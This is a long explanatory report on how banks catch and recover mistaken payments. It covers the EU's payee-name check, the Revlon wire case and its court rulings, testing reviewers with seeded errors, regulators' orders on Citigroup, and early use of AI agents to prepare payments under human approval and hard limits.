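The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes one soft warning compulsory. Before a payer authorises a credit transfer in euro, the bank must check whether the payee's name matches the account number. The regulation mainly concerns instant payments, which must reach the payee within ten seconds, but the check covers ordinary transfers too. Previously, banks could rely on the account number without verifying the name.

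The payer types a name and an account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. If they almost match, perhaps because of an accent mark or a different spelling, the payer sees the name on the account. If they don't match, the bank must warn the payer that the money may go to someone else.

Banks in the euro area have had to offer the check since 9 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *Euro area payment service providers now required to offer instant transfers*, 2025), and those in other member states have until 9 July 2027 (European Central Bank, *Instant payments regulation*). Most banks need a common way to ask one another these questions, and the industry's scheme for this took effect on 5 October 2025 (The Paypers, *EPC's Verification of Payee scheme rulebook enters into effect*, 2025).

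The check is good at catching a correct payee name paired with the wrong account number. If the joinery firm's finance manager copies the account number from another supplier's invoice, she will get a warning because the names differ. She will also get one if a fraudster emails her "new bank details" for the timber merchant and the account is in the fraudster's own name.

But if she picks the wrong supplier from a saved list, the name and number will match, because both belong to the wrong firm. The check also doesn't cover the amount, the currency or the date. It would not have stopped the Revlon payment, Deutsche Bank's transfer to the hedge fund or Bithumb's payout, because they all went to the right payees.

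By law, a bank may not use the check to stop the payer from authorising the transfer, so the check can only serve as a soft warning. This is sensible when a business trades under a name that differs from the one on its account. But the payer takes on some risk by going ahead. If the bank did the check properly, it isn't liable when the money reaches the wrong account because the payer gave the wrong number, and it must explain this to the payer. If the bank failed to do the check and the money went to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payer.

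Businesses can opt out when they submit many payments as a package. This spares them from dealing with many mismatches on payroll day, but staff are also least likely to read these payments one by one. A firm that opts out could check each name and number when it adds a payee to its records and whenever the details change.

A mismatch also has to reach somebody who will act on it. *Citibank Ignored Red Flags About $45M Wire Fraud, Suit Says* (Kim, 2025) reports on an American lawsuit alleging that Citibank processed fraudulent payments after detecting that the names didn't match. These are one side's claims, and they concern fraud rather than an approval error.

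### Hard blocks and urgent payments

Hard blocks will sometimes stop a payment that is correct and urgent. A late wire can delay a house purchase, and a bank that is late paying collateral to a clearing house may be in serious trouble within hours.

European lawmakers accepted a version of this objection in the same regulation. Many banks had been comparing the payer and payee of every transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. The large majority of the payments they flagged involved nobody on the lists, but banks had no time to establish this during an instant payment, so they rejected it. The EU now requires banks offering instant payments to check their own customers against those lists at least once a day, and forbids them to repeat that check during an instant transfer.

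A bank can review requests to raise its own payment limits before the payments are urgent. If the treasury department knows on Monday that it will send a payee $3 billion on Thursday, it can ask on Monday for a higher limit that applies only to that payee and only on Thursday. The approver then has time to read the contract.

The regulation also lets customers set a maximum for instant payments, per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse anything above it. Customers can raise the maximum whenever they like, so it won't stop someone determined to pay, but someone who exceeds it by typing an extra zero has to change a separate setting before the payment can go through. A daily maximum also covers a large payment split into several small ones.

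Some urgent payments will still hit a limit without notice, so the bank needs someone outside the team who can lift the block within minutes. That person should see the customer's instruction and the total leaving the bank, because relying on the maker's message that the payment is urgent and correct would make them another checker primed to expect no error.

The person also has to be at work. The Citigroup trade took place on a UK bank holiday, when the team that normally watched the firm's own orders was on leave. Another desk was covering, and 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared within six seconds. That desk did not escalate any of them, and was busy phoning around the firm to find out why the market had fallen.

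## Finding and recovering a wrong payment after release

Even with good reviewers and sensible limits, a bank will occasionally send a wrong payment and have to find the mistake and ask for the money back. Citibank took 28 months to reach agreement with the last of the Revlon lenders it had paid by mistake. The bank was slow to start, and then it faced a New York legal rule that sometimes lets a lender keep a mistaken payment.

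### From the cash break to the recall notice

The first step is to detect the cash break by comparing what the bank sent with a figure that didn't come from the maker's entry. Citibank had both figures on the evening of the Revlon payment. It had the interest notices, and soon after the wires went out it generated SWIFT messages listing what each lender had received (Furman, 2021, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*).

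Staff then have to find out whether the money has left the bank. They should check the wire confirmations or the bank's account at the Federal Reserve rather than rely on the payment record, which they could misread just as they misread the entry. If the mistake is only on the bank's own books, someone should block the customer from using the balance, and a colleague can then reverse the mistake.

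Citibank's staff looked for the cause of the error before they sent any recall notices, but a bank can ask for its money back before it knows why it overpaid. Citibank knew it had meant to pay only interest, and it had the SWIFT messages, so it could probably have sent the notices three or four hours earlier.

Meanwhile, someone should stop any payment that might repeat the mistake or that depends on getting the money back. In 1989 Security Pacific, an American bank, sent nearly $2 million to the wrong payee and asked for it back. It expected the money back that afternoon, so it sent the same amount to the right payee, although its customer's account didn't hold enough to cover the payment. The courts let the first payee keep the money.

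A recall notice should tell the recipient how much arrived, how much was due, how much to return and whose money it is. Citibank spread this information over several messages. It described the principal in the second batch of notices as an additional amount "included in your interest payment in error". It didn't state that the money was its own until a few days later. Allstate, one of the managers, replied on 17 August that it was "not at all clear" that Citibank had paid the funds in error.

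In a single notice, Citibank could have told one of the funds that it had sent $3,411,436.99, of which $29,544.59 was interest and the other $3,381,892.40 was Citibank's own money. The same notice could have asked the fund to hold Citibank's money untouched and return it that day to a stated account. The bank should send such a notice to both the custodian holding the money and the manager who decides what to do with it.

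Staff should copy the entry, the messages and the system logs before anyone corrects the books. Early in the lawsuit, Citibank argued that the lenders couldn't have treated the loan as repaid, because Citibank kept the official register of the debt. It changed its argument after evidence emerged that the register may have shown the loan as fully repaid at some point on 11 or 12 August. Dated correcting entries at least let a bank show what its books contained at each moment.

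### How long it took to find the errors

The table divides the delay into the time before anyone noticed the mistake and the time before anyone acted on it. It includes Citigroup's 2022 share order, although that was a trade rather than a payment.

| Case | What led to the discovery | Time to discovery | Further time to a recall, halt or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Pacific, 1989 | Unknown | Unknown | Recall about two hours and 15 minutes after the wire |
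| Citibank to Revlon's lenders, 2020 | The next morning's reconciliation | About 15 hours | Nearly five hours |
| Citigroup's share order, 2022 | A strange figure in a risk report | About 11 minutes | About three minutes |
| Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, 2024 | A problem with account balances | 90 minutes after posting | Several hours |
| Bithumb, 2026 | A check of a test account | About 20 minutes | About 15 minutes |

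The Revlon payment took the longest to discover, and it is the only one in the table that staff are known to have found through a scheduled daily reconciliation. In the quicker cases, somebody happened to look at a balance or total during the working day. A bank can't count on that, so it has to decide how often to check balances and totals.

The size of the loss depends more on how long recipients can use the money than on how quickly the sender finds the mistake. Bithumb found its mistake within half an hour and still lost money, because its customers could trade immediately. Most of Citibank's 15-hour delay fell overnight, when few of the lenders' managers were at work.

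### What more frequent reconciliation would save

Suppose a bank mistakenly sends $100 million to 50 firms just after 10 a.m. on Monday. The firms work from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and together spend $5 million of the money each working hour. Once the bank finds the error, it takes an hour to send recall notices, and the firms then stop spending. The bank permanently loses a fifth of what they have spent.

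| How often the bank reconciles | Error found | Notices sent | Money already used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily at 9 a.m. | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | $45 million | $9 million |
| At 9 a.m., 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. | Monday, 1 p.m. | Monday, 2 p.m. | $20 million | $4 million |
| Every hour | Monday, 11 a.m. | Monday, noon | $10 million | $2 million |
| Every 15 minutes | Monday, 10:15 a.m. | Monday, 11:15 a.m. | $6.25 million | $1.25 million |

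In this example, going from daily to hourly reconciliation saves $7 million, and going from hourly to every 15 minutes saves only another $750,000. The bank could save the same $750,000 by keeping hourly reconciliation and preparing a recall notice in advance, so that staff can send it in 15 minutes instead of an hour.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms, since some breaks clear when an expected payment arrives later in the day. A bank could limit the hourly check to large payments and payments where a maker has overridden a default.

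An earlier recall of the Revlon payment might also have reached people who were willing to comply. At HPS, an analyst wrote on the afternoon of 12 August that the firm would send the money back "first thing tomorrow", but a managing director overruled him. A vice president at Medalist told the custodian to return the principal, but the firm reversed this the next morning after a call with other lenders and lawyers. The custodian for a third manager, Greywolf, returned one client's money before Greywolf heard about the payment, and Greywolf then told the custodian to recover it.

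### When a recipient may keep the money

In New York, someone who receives money by mistake generally has to return it, however careless the payer was. Lawyers call this restitution. A recipient may have a defence if the payment led him to change his position so much that making him repay it would be unjust.

The rule is easiest to accept when nobody owed the recipient anything. Keele (2022), in *A Billion-Dollar Mistake*, cites the arrest of a sheriff's office employee in Louisiana who was accused of keeping $1.2 million sent to her account by mistake. The right outcome is less obvious when the recipient is a creditor and the payment matches the debt.

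Suppose the joinery firm owes the timber merchant $10,000, due today. The firm orders the wire and then cancels it, but its bank sends the money anyway. Under an exception called "discharge for value", the merchant can keep the money if he did nothing to mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. If the bank had sent $100,000, the exception would cover only the $10,000 he was owed.

Security Pacific's mistake in 1989 was very similar. Its customer Spedley, an Australian company, owed $1,974,267.97 to Banque Worms, a French bank. At 12:36 a.m. on the day the debt was due, Spedley ordered Security Pacific to pay it. Three hours later Spedley cancelled the order and named a different payee, but Security Pacific paid Banque Worms at 11:30 a.m. Security Pacific reported the mistake at about 1:45 p.m.

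In 1991 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided that the exception applied and that Banque Worms did not have to show that it had relied on the payment. The judges wanted wire transfers to be final, so that a creditor who receives money it is owed can be sure of keeping it. They also thought that banks could minimize such mistakes by using commercially reasonable security procedures.

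### Why the district court let the lenders keep the money

Judge Furman had to follow *Banque Worms*, but Citibank and the lenders disagreed about how it applied. Citibank first argued that the loan wasn't due for another three years. Furman rejected this argument because New York had taken the exception from the *Restatement of Restitution*, a 1937 summary of the law, which requires only that the recipient be a creditor. Revlon's lenders were creditors whether or not the loan was due.

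Citibank also argued that it could still give notice of the mistake until the lenders had credited the payment to Revlon in their books. Furman held that notice counted only if the lenders had it when they received the money, so Citibank's recall notices made no legal difference. He relied on *Banque Worms*, where a warning after two hours had come too late. The lenders' bookkeeping also varied so much that Citibank's test would have led to a dispute in every case.

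The remaining question was whether the lenders should have recognised the mistake when the money arrived. Furman found that they had good reason to believe Revlon was repaying the loan, because each payment matched the debt to the penny and no bank seemed to have made such a mistake before. Several managers testified that Revlon's billionaire owner, Ronald Perelman, had found money for the company in the past when they thought it unlikely.

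Citibank's notices also supported the lenders' case. Under the loan agreement, interest was due on 28 August or on the date of any repayment. Citibank described interest as "due" on 11 August, which was correct only if Revlon was repaying principal that day. Furman concluded that it would have been "borderline irrational" for the lenders to suspect that such a sophisticated bank had made a mistake of nearly $1 billion.

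The judge didn't claim this was the fairest result. The lenders had not relied on the money to their detriment before Citibank asked for it back, and he wrote that without the earlier decisions it was "far from clear" that he would have let them keep it.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 8 September 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated the district court's judgment on two grounds, one of which was that the debt wasn't due. In *Banque Worms*, New York's judges had protected a creditor who receives money "to which it is entitled", and the Second Circuit applied those words literally. JD Supra's *What Inquiring Minds Should Have Known* explains that a lender has this "present entitlement" once the loan matures or the lender accelerates it after a default. A lender repaid three years early therefore could not keep the principal, though the timber merchant could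 still keep his $10,000.

The other ground was that the lenders had enough warning to make them ask questions. The court listed four signs that they could have seen on 11 August:

- Citibank had not told them that a repayment was coming. Revlon had to give three business days' notice of one, and Citibank had to pass this on promptly.
- The lenders themselves believed that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion.
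- The loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so Revlon could have bought back at least part of it for much less than the full price.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had offered to exchange some other notes so that the 2016 loan wouldn't fall due early. It had no reason to do this if it was about to repay the loan.

The payments matched the debt exactly, but that explained none of these facts. In the court's view, a prudent investor would have phoned Citibank. The sample notice reproduced in Furman's decision gave a number for questions, but none of the ten managers called. If one had called that evening, Citibank's staff would presumably have said that they had sent only interest, which would have exposed the mistake.

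Furman asked whether the lenders had reasonably believed that the payment was genuine, while the Second Circuit asked whether a prudent person would have checked if checking could have saved him from losing money. Revlon's lenders had nothing to gain from a phone call, so their failure to make one was poor evidence that everything looked normal.

Judge Park, who agreed with the result, thought the case was simpler. Alston & Bird's *Debtholders Are Not Entitled to Keep $500 Million* (2022) quotes his view that you can't keep money sent to you by mistake "unless you're entitled to it anyway."

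Judge Leval, who wrote the main opinion, also doubted whether the exception covers accidents at all, but no other judge joined him on this point. Security Pacific had meant to pay Spedley's debt, whereas Citibank never meant to pay Revlon's. If courts adopted his view, a bank would have a better claim after misunderstanding its software than after knowingly sending a payment that its customer had cancelled.

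### Who should bear the loss

The best argument for the lenders is that only Citibank could have prevented the error, since they had no control over Flexcube or the people who approved the payment. A bank that must pay for its mistakes has a reason to improve its screens and procedures, and creditors can reinvest their money without worrying that someone will ask for it back. Furman added that *Banque Worms* had been the law for nearly 30 years and that New York was still a centre for low-fee wire transfers.

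The Loan Syndications and Trading Association, a trade group, argued that agents such as Citibank work on thin margins, and that making them insure against mistakes would cost borrowers and lenders more than requiring recipients to return the money. For an agent earning $100,000 a year from a loan, a $500 million loss would equal 5,000 years of fees.

Keeping the money would also have given the lenders a windfall, because $500 million of the loan was worth $100 million to $150 million at the market price that August. Returning it would have left them with the loan they had agreed to make.

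The case for returning the money seems stronger here. Finality matters most to someone who has already used a payment, and the lenders had held this one for less than a day. The 30 years of experience are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the debt in *Banque Worms* was already due, and the Second Circuit found no sign that the leading cases from other courts involved early repayment either. Banks may not have faced the larger risk that Furman's ruling gave them during those years.

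But the general rule also has a drawback, because a recipient who has spent the money in good faith may have to prove in court that repaying it would be unjust. Creditors don't have to prove this under *Banque Worms*.

### Contract clauses and payment notices

After the 2021 decision, lenders and agents added "erroneous payment" provisions to standard loan agreements without waiting for the appeal, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Second Circuit Determines Agent’s Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders Does Not*. Some lawyers call these provisions "Revlon blockers". Haynes Boone's *The Return of Normalcy in Revlon Case* says they are meant to protect agents in similar circumstances.

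Such a clause lets the agent rely on the lender's promise instead of arguing about what the lender noticed. Suppose a lender has agreed that if the agent identifies any amount as a mistake, the lender will return it within two business days, whether or not the loan is due. The agent then has to show that it made a mistake and asked for the money.

The clause remains useful after the appeal because, without it, a lender might be able to keep a mistaken payment of a debt that is already due. But it binds only parties that agreed to it. The timber merchant has no contract with the joinery firm's bank, and an older loan agreement may lack the clause unless it has been amended.

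Furman had suggested improving the payment notices, an even cheaper remedy. A bank would tell the recipient the exact amount of the coming wire, that it was for interest only, and that any excess was an error the recipient was not entitled to keep. He thought the parties would almost surely have avoided the lawsuit if Citibank had used such language.

For this to work, the bank must send the notice before the payment, and staff must prepare it from the loan agreement or the customer's instructions rather than from the payment entry. Banks would also have to send notices consistently. Furman pointed out that if a notice always arrived a set time before a payment, a payment without one would be a warning.

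### What Citibank got back

After the appeal, the case returned to Judge Furman, and in December 2022 all ten managers agreed to return the remaining $504 million. Bloomberg News' *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory* reported that Furman dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 60 days to reopen it if they didn't complete the settlement.

No widely reported decision up to October 2026 appears to have changed the rule, though a less prominent case could have. The Second Circuit is a federal court that was interpreting state law, so New York's Court of Appeals could still read the exception differently. The federal judges considered asking that court for its reading but decided not to, mainly because this would have added at least a year.

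The disputed money was still available to return when Citibank won it back. The bank filed its first lawsuit on 17 August 2020, within a week of the payment, and the court promptly barred the managers from moving the funds. The order stayed in force through the trial and even after Furman ruled against the bank. Some managers had also set the money aside themselves. At HPS, the managing director told staff to leave it out of the cash reports "so we don't invest it by accident".

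A bank can't rely on recovering a wrong payment through the courts. The recipient may spend the money before the notice arrives or go bankrupt before the case ends, and the bank may then win a judgment it can't collect.

Even a bank that recovers the full amount goes without the money in the meantime. At 2 percent a year, $504 million would have earned about $23.5 million over the 28 months. Citibank also had to pay for a six-day trial and an appeal, and sue lenders for whom it was acting as agent. It had to explain the mistake to its regulators, and its chief executive, Jane Fraser, called it a "massive unforced error", according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*.

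Revlon had also filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, while the appeal was pending, so the managers who returned the $504 million were acting for lenders to a bankrupt company.

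## Testing whether approval catches errors

In his 2021 decision on the Revlon payment, Judge Furman inferred that triple approval "has generally been successful" because such a mistake was unprecedented. Auditors and managers need better evidence to judge the control, because a bank can go years without a disaster even if its reviewers catch very little.

The mistake may also have been less unusual than it seemed. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) cites a brief filed in the appeal that identified public reports of five mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. This weakens the judge's premise, but it doesn't show that triple approval works badly, because some of those wires may have had only one reviewer or none.

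### What a lack of disasters can mean

Suppose three banks each enter a million large payments and each suffers one serious loss.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the makers entered | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Errors the reviewers caught | 990 | 0 | 500 |
| Errors that other controls caught | 9 | 9 | 499 |
| Serious losses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bank A has excellent reviewers. Bank B's makers seldom make mistakes, but its reviewers are useless. Bank C's reviewers miss half of the errors, but hard blocks and reconciliation stop nearly all of those. The judge's inference is right only about Bank A, and an auditor can't tell from the number of losses which of the three banks they are looking at.

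The difference matters when a bank's staff or software changes. If Bank B replaces its experienced makers with new staff who make 1,000 errors, its reviewers will catch none of them, and the bank will have about 100 losses instead of one. Bank C could lose a hard block in a software upgrade, much as Bithumb lost its approval step.

### Records that tell the explanations apart

Most banks already have some of the records that an auditor needs, though often in different departments.

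| Record | If reviewers catch the errors | If makers seldom err | If other controls catch what reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections for a wrong amount, payee or setting | Many | Few | Few compared with the errors found later |
| Time spent per approval | Long enough to read the documents | Could be long or short | Often too short to read the documents |
| Errors found after approval | Few | Few | Many |
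| Near misses | Few after approval | Few | Many, stopped by blocks, reconciliation or recall |

The bank has to record the reason for each rejection, because the number of rejections alone doesn't show how many wrong payments a checker caught. If a checker sends back 400 payments a year and 370 of them only lacked an attachment, he caught at most 30 wrong payments. A low number is also ambiguous, since a checker will reject nothing if the makers made no errors or if he never examined the payments.

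To separate these explanations, the bank needs to know how often makers err. It can take a random sample of saved entries before the reviewers see them and have other staff prepare the same payments from the original documents. Suppose they find five wrong entries in 5,000, or one in 1,000. At that rate, a bank that enters 250,000 wires a year should have about 250 wrong ones. If its reviewers rejected 40 wrong entries last year, they caught about 16 percent.

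Five errors is a small number, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 580. Even at 80, the reviewers would have caught only half.

Review time is easier to measure if the software records when a reviewer opens an entry and when he approves it. Nobody can compare a payment with a three-page letter in eight seconds, so a very short time is good evidence that the reviewer didn't compare them. A long time is weak evidence that he did, because he may have left the entry open while doing something else. Comparing times for ordinary and unusual payments also helps. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on both a simple wire and a loan roll-up, he is probably treating the roll-up as a simple wire. Managers shouldn't set a minimum time, since staff would leave the screen open until it had passed.

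Banks discover errors that reviewers missed through cash breaks, customer complaints, returned payments and audits. For each one, the bank should record who approved the entry and what that person could see at the time. If reviewers rejected 180 wrong entries last year and staff later found another 20 that reviewers had approved, the reviewers caught at most 90 percent of the errors. The true figure is lower if some errors are still undiscovered.

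A bank can estimate how many errors both reviewers miss by having them check the same entries without seeing each other's results. Suppose the checker finds 40 errors and the approver finds 36, including 30 of the checker's 40, or 75 percent. If the approver finds 75 percent of all errors, the total is 36 / 0.75, or 48. Together the two found 46 different errors, so they missed about two. In general, if one reviewer finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same errors, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*.

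Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, and it undercounts when some fish are impossible to catch. Two reviewers who misunderstand Flexcube in the same way will miss every error caused by that misunderstanding. The overlap in the errors they do find will make them look thorough, and the estimate of total errors will be too low.

The bank should record which control caught each near miss. A count alone, like the one the Financial Times obtained from Citigroup, can't show whether approval is working. If reconciliation or a hard block caught 18 of last year's 20 near misses after reviewers had approved the payments, the bank resembles Bank C. The record should also have a category for luck, such as when an honest recipient phones to ask why he was overpaid.

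### Planting errors on purpose

These records cover only errors that happened to occur, and a bank may have too few faulty roll-ups to learn anything from them. It can also measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by placing deliberate ones, called seeded errors, among test items.

The test needs a copy of the payment system that cannot release money. Someone outside the payments team should confirm that the copy has no connection to Fedwire, CHIPS or SWIFT, no working credentials for them, and a ledger separate from the real one. The copy should have the same screens, defaults and warnings as the live system, because a clearer screen would help reviewers catch errors they would miss in their normal work.

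The seeded entries should include unusual transactions and misleading screens as well as typing mistakes.

| Test entry | What the reviewer sees | What the system would do | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped amount | $10,000 on the form and $100,000 on the screen | Send $100,000 | Reject |
| Gross amount | A figure that matches a genuine list of trades | Send the gross amount when only the net is due | Reject |
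| Incomplete override | A wash account in the field with the obvious name | Wire out the whole principal | Reject |
| Missing total | An expected-looking number where the total should be | Send a much larger sum | Reject |
| Complete override | An unusual entry with every field set properly | Send only the interest | Approve |

Without the last entry, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything odd. Most entries in the test should be correct, and some of the correct ones should look odd.

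The organisers must run every entry through the copy and list the wires it would have produced. They should base the answer key on that list, because the people who design the test may share the reviewers' false beliefs. If the Citibank team had written a test on the morning of 11 August 2020, it would probably have included an entry with only PRINCIPAL set to the wash account and marked it as correct.

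Reviewers should work with their usual documents, deadlines and interruptions. If the maker normally sends an email describing the payment, the test should include one, and sometimes the description should be wrong. A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer found the planted error. For example, a checker who returns a faulty roll-up because the letter has no date hasn't caught the problem with the principal.

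The approver needs to be tested on a separate set of errors. If a checker catches 55 of 60, only five reach the approver, which is too few to judge him by. The organisers can send him another 60 that already carry a checker's sign-off, and a similar set without one. If he misses fewer in the set without a sign-off, seeing a colleague's sign-off is probably making him less careful.

Testers should report results separately for each kind of error. Suppose reviewers miss two of 60 mistyped amounts and 52 of 60 incomplete overrides. If mistyped amounts make up 99 percent of the bank's real errors of these two kinds, the average miss rate is only about 4 percent. A manager who saw only that average would not know that reviewers miss nearly nine in ten incomplete overrides.

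### How much a perfect score proves

If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, and each attempt is independent, the chance that they catch all *n* seeded errors is

(1 − *m*)*ⁿ*.

If the true miss rate is 5 percent, the chance of catching all 60 seeded errors is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent, so a perfect score is unlikely but possible. After a perfect score, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which a perfect score would happen just 5 percent of the time. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeded errors.

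| Seeded errors | Misses | Upper limit on the true miss rate, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5 percent |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9 percent |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7 percent |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0 percent |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6 percent |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1 percent |

By the same arithmetic, if a bank has processed 100 loan roll-ups without a disaster, the chance of a disaster in each one could still be as high as about 3 percent.

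Large tests take a long time because reviewers must also check the correct entries. If one entry in 20 is wrong, a test with 300 seeded errors requires 6,000 entries, which take 100 hours to review at a minute each. For unusual payments that need 20 minutes each, the same test would take 2,000 hours. The bank could cut this to 400 hours by putting an error in one entry out of four, but reviewers would soon notice the high number of errors.

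The formula also assumes that misses are independent, which isn't true if one reviewer handles many of the errors. Someone who misunderstands a field will miss that kind of error every time. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of errors each person sees and *r* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1.

Suppose 15 reviewers each get 20 of the 300 seeded errors and *r* is 0.2, which is only a guess. The divisor is 4.8, so the 300 errors count as about 63 independent ones, and a perfect score is consistent with a miss rate of up to nearly 5 percent instead of 1 percent. If the whole team learned the software from the same colleague, the errors may count as even fewer. Planting many different errors among many reviewers is better than repeating one incomplete override 300 times.

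### People look harder when they know it is a test

Reviewers who have been told to expect planted errors will probably read more carefully than usual. They also see errors far more often in a test, perhaps one wrong entry in 20 compared with one in 10,000 in their daily work.

When reviewers know they are being tested, a bad result is more convincing than a good one. If they miss 30 percent of the seeded errors while looking for them, they will probably miss at least as many when they are not. If they miss none, the bank knows they can catch such errors when they try. That is still useful because it rules out, for the errors tested, the kind of misunderstanding Citibank's staff had.

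The bank can make the test more realistic by telling staff that tests will happen during the year but not when. On the chosen morning, it can direct some reviewers to the copy of the system, where the screen and queue look the same as usual, while colleagues handle the real payments so that none goes out late. Putting seeded errors in the live system would be even more realistic, but an approved error could become a real wire.

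Approval times roughly show how much the test changed reviewers' behaviour. If reviewers normally spend 20 seconds on a wire but spent 90 seconds in the test, the result is weak evidence of how they normally work. Managers should avoid using the scores to punish individuals, because reviewers who fear for their jobs may reject anything unfamiliar or warn one another which entries are fake.

### Evidence that a control exists

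Auditors often test approval by checking a sample of released payments for the required approvals. If all 60 payments in a random sample have them, the auditors can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of payments lack an approval. The test does not measure how many errors the reviewers miss. The Revlon payment would have passed because all three people had recorded their approval in writing.

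An auditor can confirm that the control exists by checking the written policy, the software settings that stop makers from releasing their own entries, and the signed approvals. These checks are worth doing, particularly after an upgrade, but only the catch rate shows whether the control works against mistakes. The orders that US regulators imposed on Citigroup, for example, cover internal controls at length but contain very little about how to measure a reviewer's performance.

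### What regulators required of Citigroup

On 7 October 2020, eight weeks after the Revlon payment, the Federal Reserve issued an order to Citigroup and the OCC issued two to Citibank. Citigroup's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2020) reproduced all three.

The Federal Reserve gave Citigroup 120 days to compare its risk management and internal controls with the requirements for capital planning, liquidity and compliance. The company then had to submit a plan to close the gaps. It also had to explain how it would show that its improved data program was producing timely and accurate data. The Federal Reserve thus required evidence of results, but for data rather than payment approval.

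The OCC's cease-and-desist order required a plan to improve Citibank's data systems, partly by automating more processing and reducing manual input. Each front-line unit had to list its operations, the significant risks and the specific controls for each risk, and assess those controls. The requirement doesn't specify how to assess the controls. A payments unit could measure its reviewers' miss rate with seeded errors, or just confirm that three people approve every large payment. Internal auditors also had to assess the bank's progress on its plan every year and explain the root causes of any significant deficiencies.

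The third order, the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), imposed the $400 million penalty and does not mention Revlon or the approval of payments. Its findings cover failures that had lasted "several years", and the violations it lists as examples concern fair housing, flood insurance law and how long the bank had held real estate. In its announcement, the OCC (2020) also attributed the penalty to "long-standing" failures. Neither the Federal Reserve's order nor the findings in the OCC's cease-and-desist order mention Revlon. Banking Dive's suggestion that the payment contributed may still be right, but the stated findings contain no evidence of it.

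In July 2024, the regulators fined Citigroup again for making too little progress. The fines totaled almost $136 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025). The OCC's share was $75 million. In its *Consent Order* (2024), the OCC found that Citibank had not met some of the 2020 requirements and lacked processes to monitor how data problems affected its reports to regulators. The OCC (2024) also said the bank had missed milestones for fixing its problems.

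The OCC's *Amendment to the October 7, 2020 Consent Order*, issued the same day, required Citibank to plan how it would check, before paying a dividend, that it was spending enough on the repairs. Neither OCC document mentions the Revlon payment or the $81 trillion credit of three months earlier.

### Where the orders stand in 2026

In December 2025, the OCC's *Order Terminating the Amendment to the Consent Order* (2025) ended the 2024 amendment but not the 2020 order that the amendment had supplemented. Neither the OCC nor the Federal Reserve appears to have announced the end of its 2020 order by early October 2026, so both orders are probably still in force. An auditor who needs to rely on this should confirm it with the regulators.

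The end of an OCC order doesn't prove that a bank's controls work. The OCC (2025) says it ends an order when the bank has complied with every article, but also when the remaining articles have become outdated or irrelevant, or when it has moved them into a new order.

Citigroup said in its *Citi Statement on OCC Removal of Amendment to Consent Order* (2025) that most of the programs in its overhaul were "at or nearly at target-state". This is evidence that Citigroup has built most of what it planned. To judge payment approval, an auditor would also need to know how many wrong payments the reviewers now catch.

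In a 2018 order, the Federal Reserve asked for something closer to this from Wells Fargo, another large US bank. Wells Fargo had to show that its improvements had made its governance and risk management program effective, and it completed two third-party reviews of those improvements before the Federal Reserve Board (2026) ended the order in March. The reviews covered a whole program rather than payment approval. A payments team could have outside reviewers write the seeded errors and the answer key, since they are less likely to share the team's beliefs about the software.

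## Approving payments and other actions prepared by software

Software has prepared payments from stored records for decades. It follows fixed rules, so staff can usually predict how it will handle an invoice. An AI agent, which is a program built on a language model, is a less predictable maker because it chooses its own steps. It carries them out in other software and explains the result in fluent prose. It can prepare hundreds of payments in the time a clerk needs for one. It may also convert a currency or edit a supplier's record along the way, and the request sent to the checker may not include either change.

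### What banks have deployed by late 2026

Banks already use AI to prepare real payments, but those that have described their systems mostly have a person approve payments before they are sent. BNY Mellon, now called BNY, described an early version of such a system, in which machine learning picks out the amount, payee and account from a client's instruction. The client then reviews and authenticates the payment, and the bank gives final approval before the platform produces a SWIFT message. The platform processed more than $9 trillion in eight months.

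BNY has since deployed what it calls digital employees, AI agents with narrow jobs, and had roughly 140 of them across the whole business by mid-2026 (PYMNTS's *BNY Names New Executive Platform Owner for Payments/Trade Client Platform*). One of them corrects payment details such as country codes and submits the payment for a person to review, according to Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*. Validations that once took five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds. This account comes from a supplier and gives no figure for how many wrong payments the reviewers catch.

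JPMorgan Chase has gone further, but only in a simulation. In November 2026, it and the South Korean company Hyundai Card reported a test in which their AI agents exchanged currencies without a person's approval. iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* (2026) describes how Hyundai Card's agent had to compare quotes and buy up to €800,000 with pounds from a London subsidiary when a Frankfurt subsidiary's account fell below €4.5 million. JPMorgan's agent verified the other agent's identity and authority, and JPMorgan's software then carried out requests within set limits and blocked one that would have left too few pounds in London.

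Requests outside the limits went to a person or failed, and JPMorgan has announced no date for commercial use (Business Standard's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals*). These are hard limits on amounts and balances, so an agent that misread the Frankfurt balance and bought €800,000 that nobody needed could still have stayed within them. JPMorganChase's submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes controls the bank is still building, including limited authority for each agent, referral of higher-risk actions and a human override.

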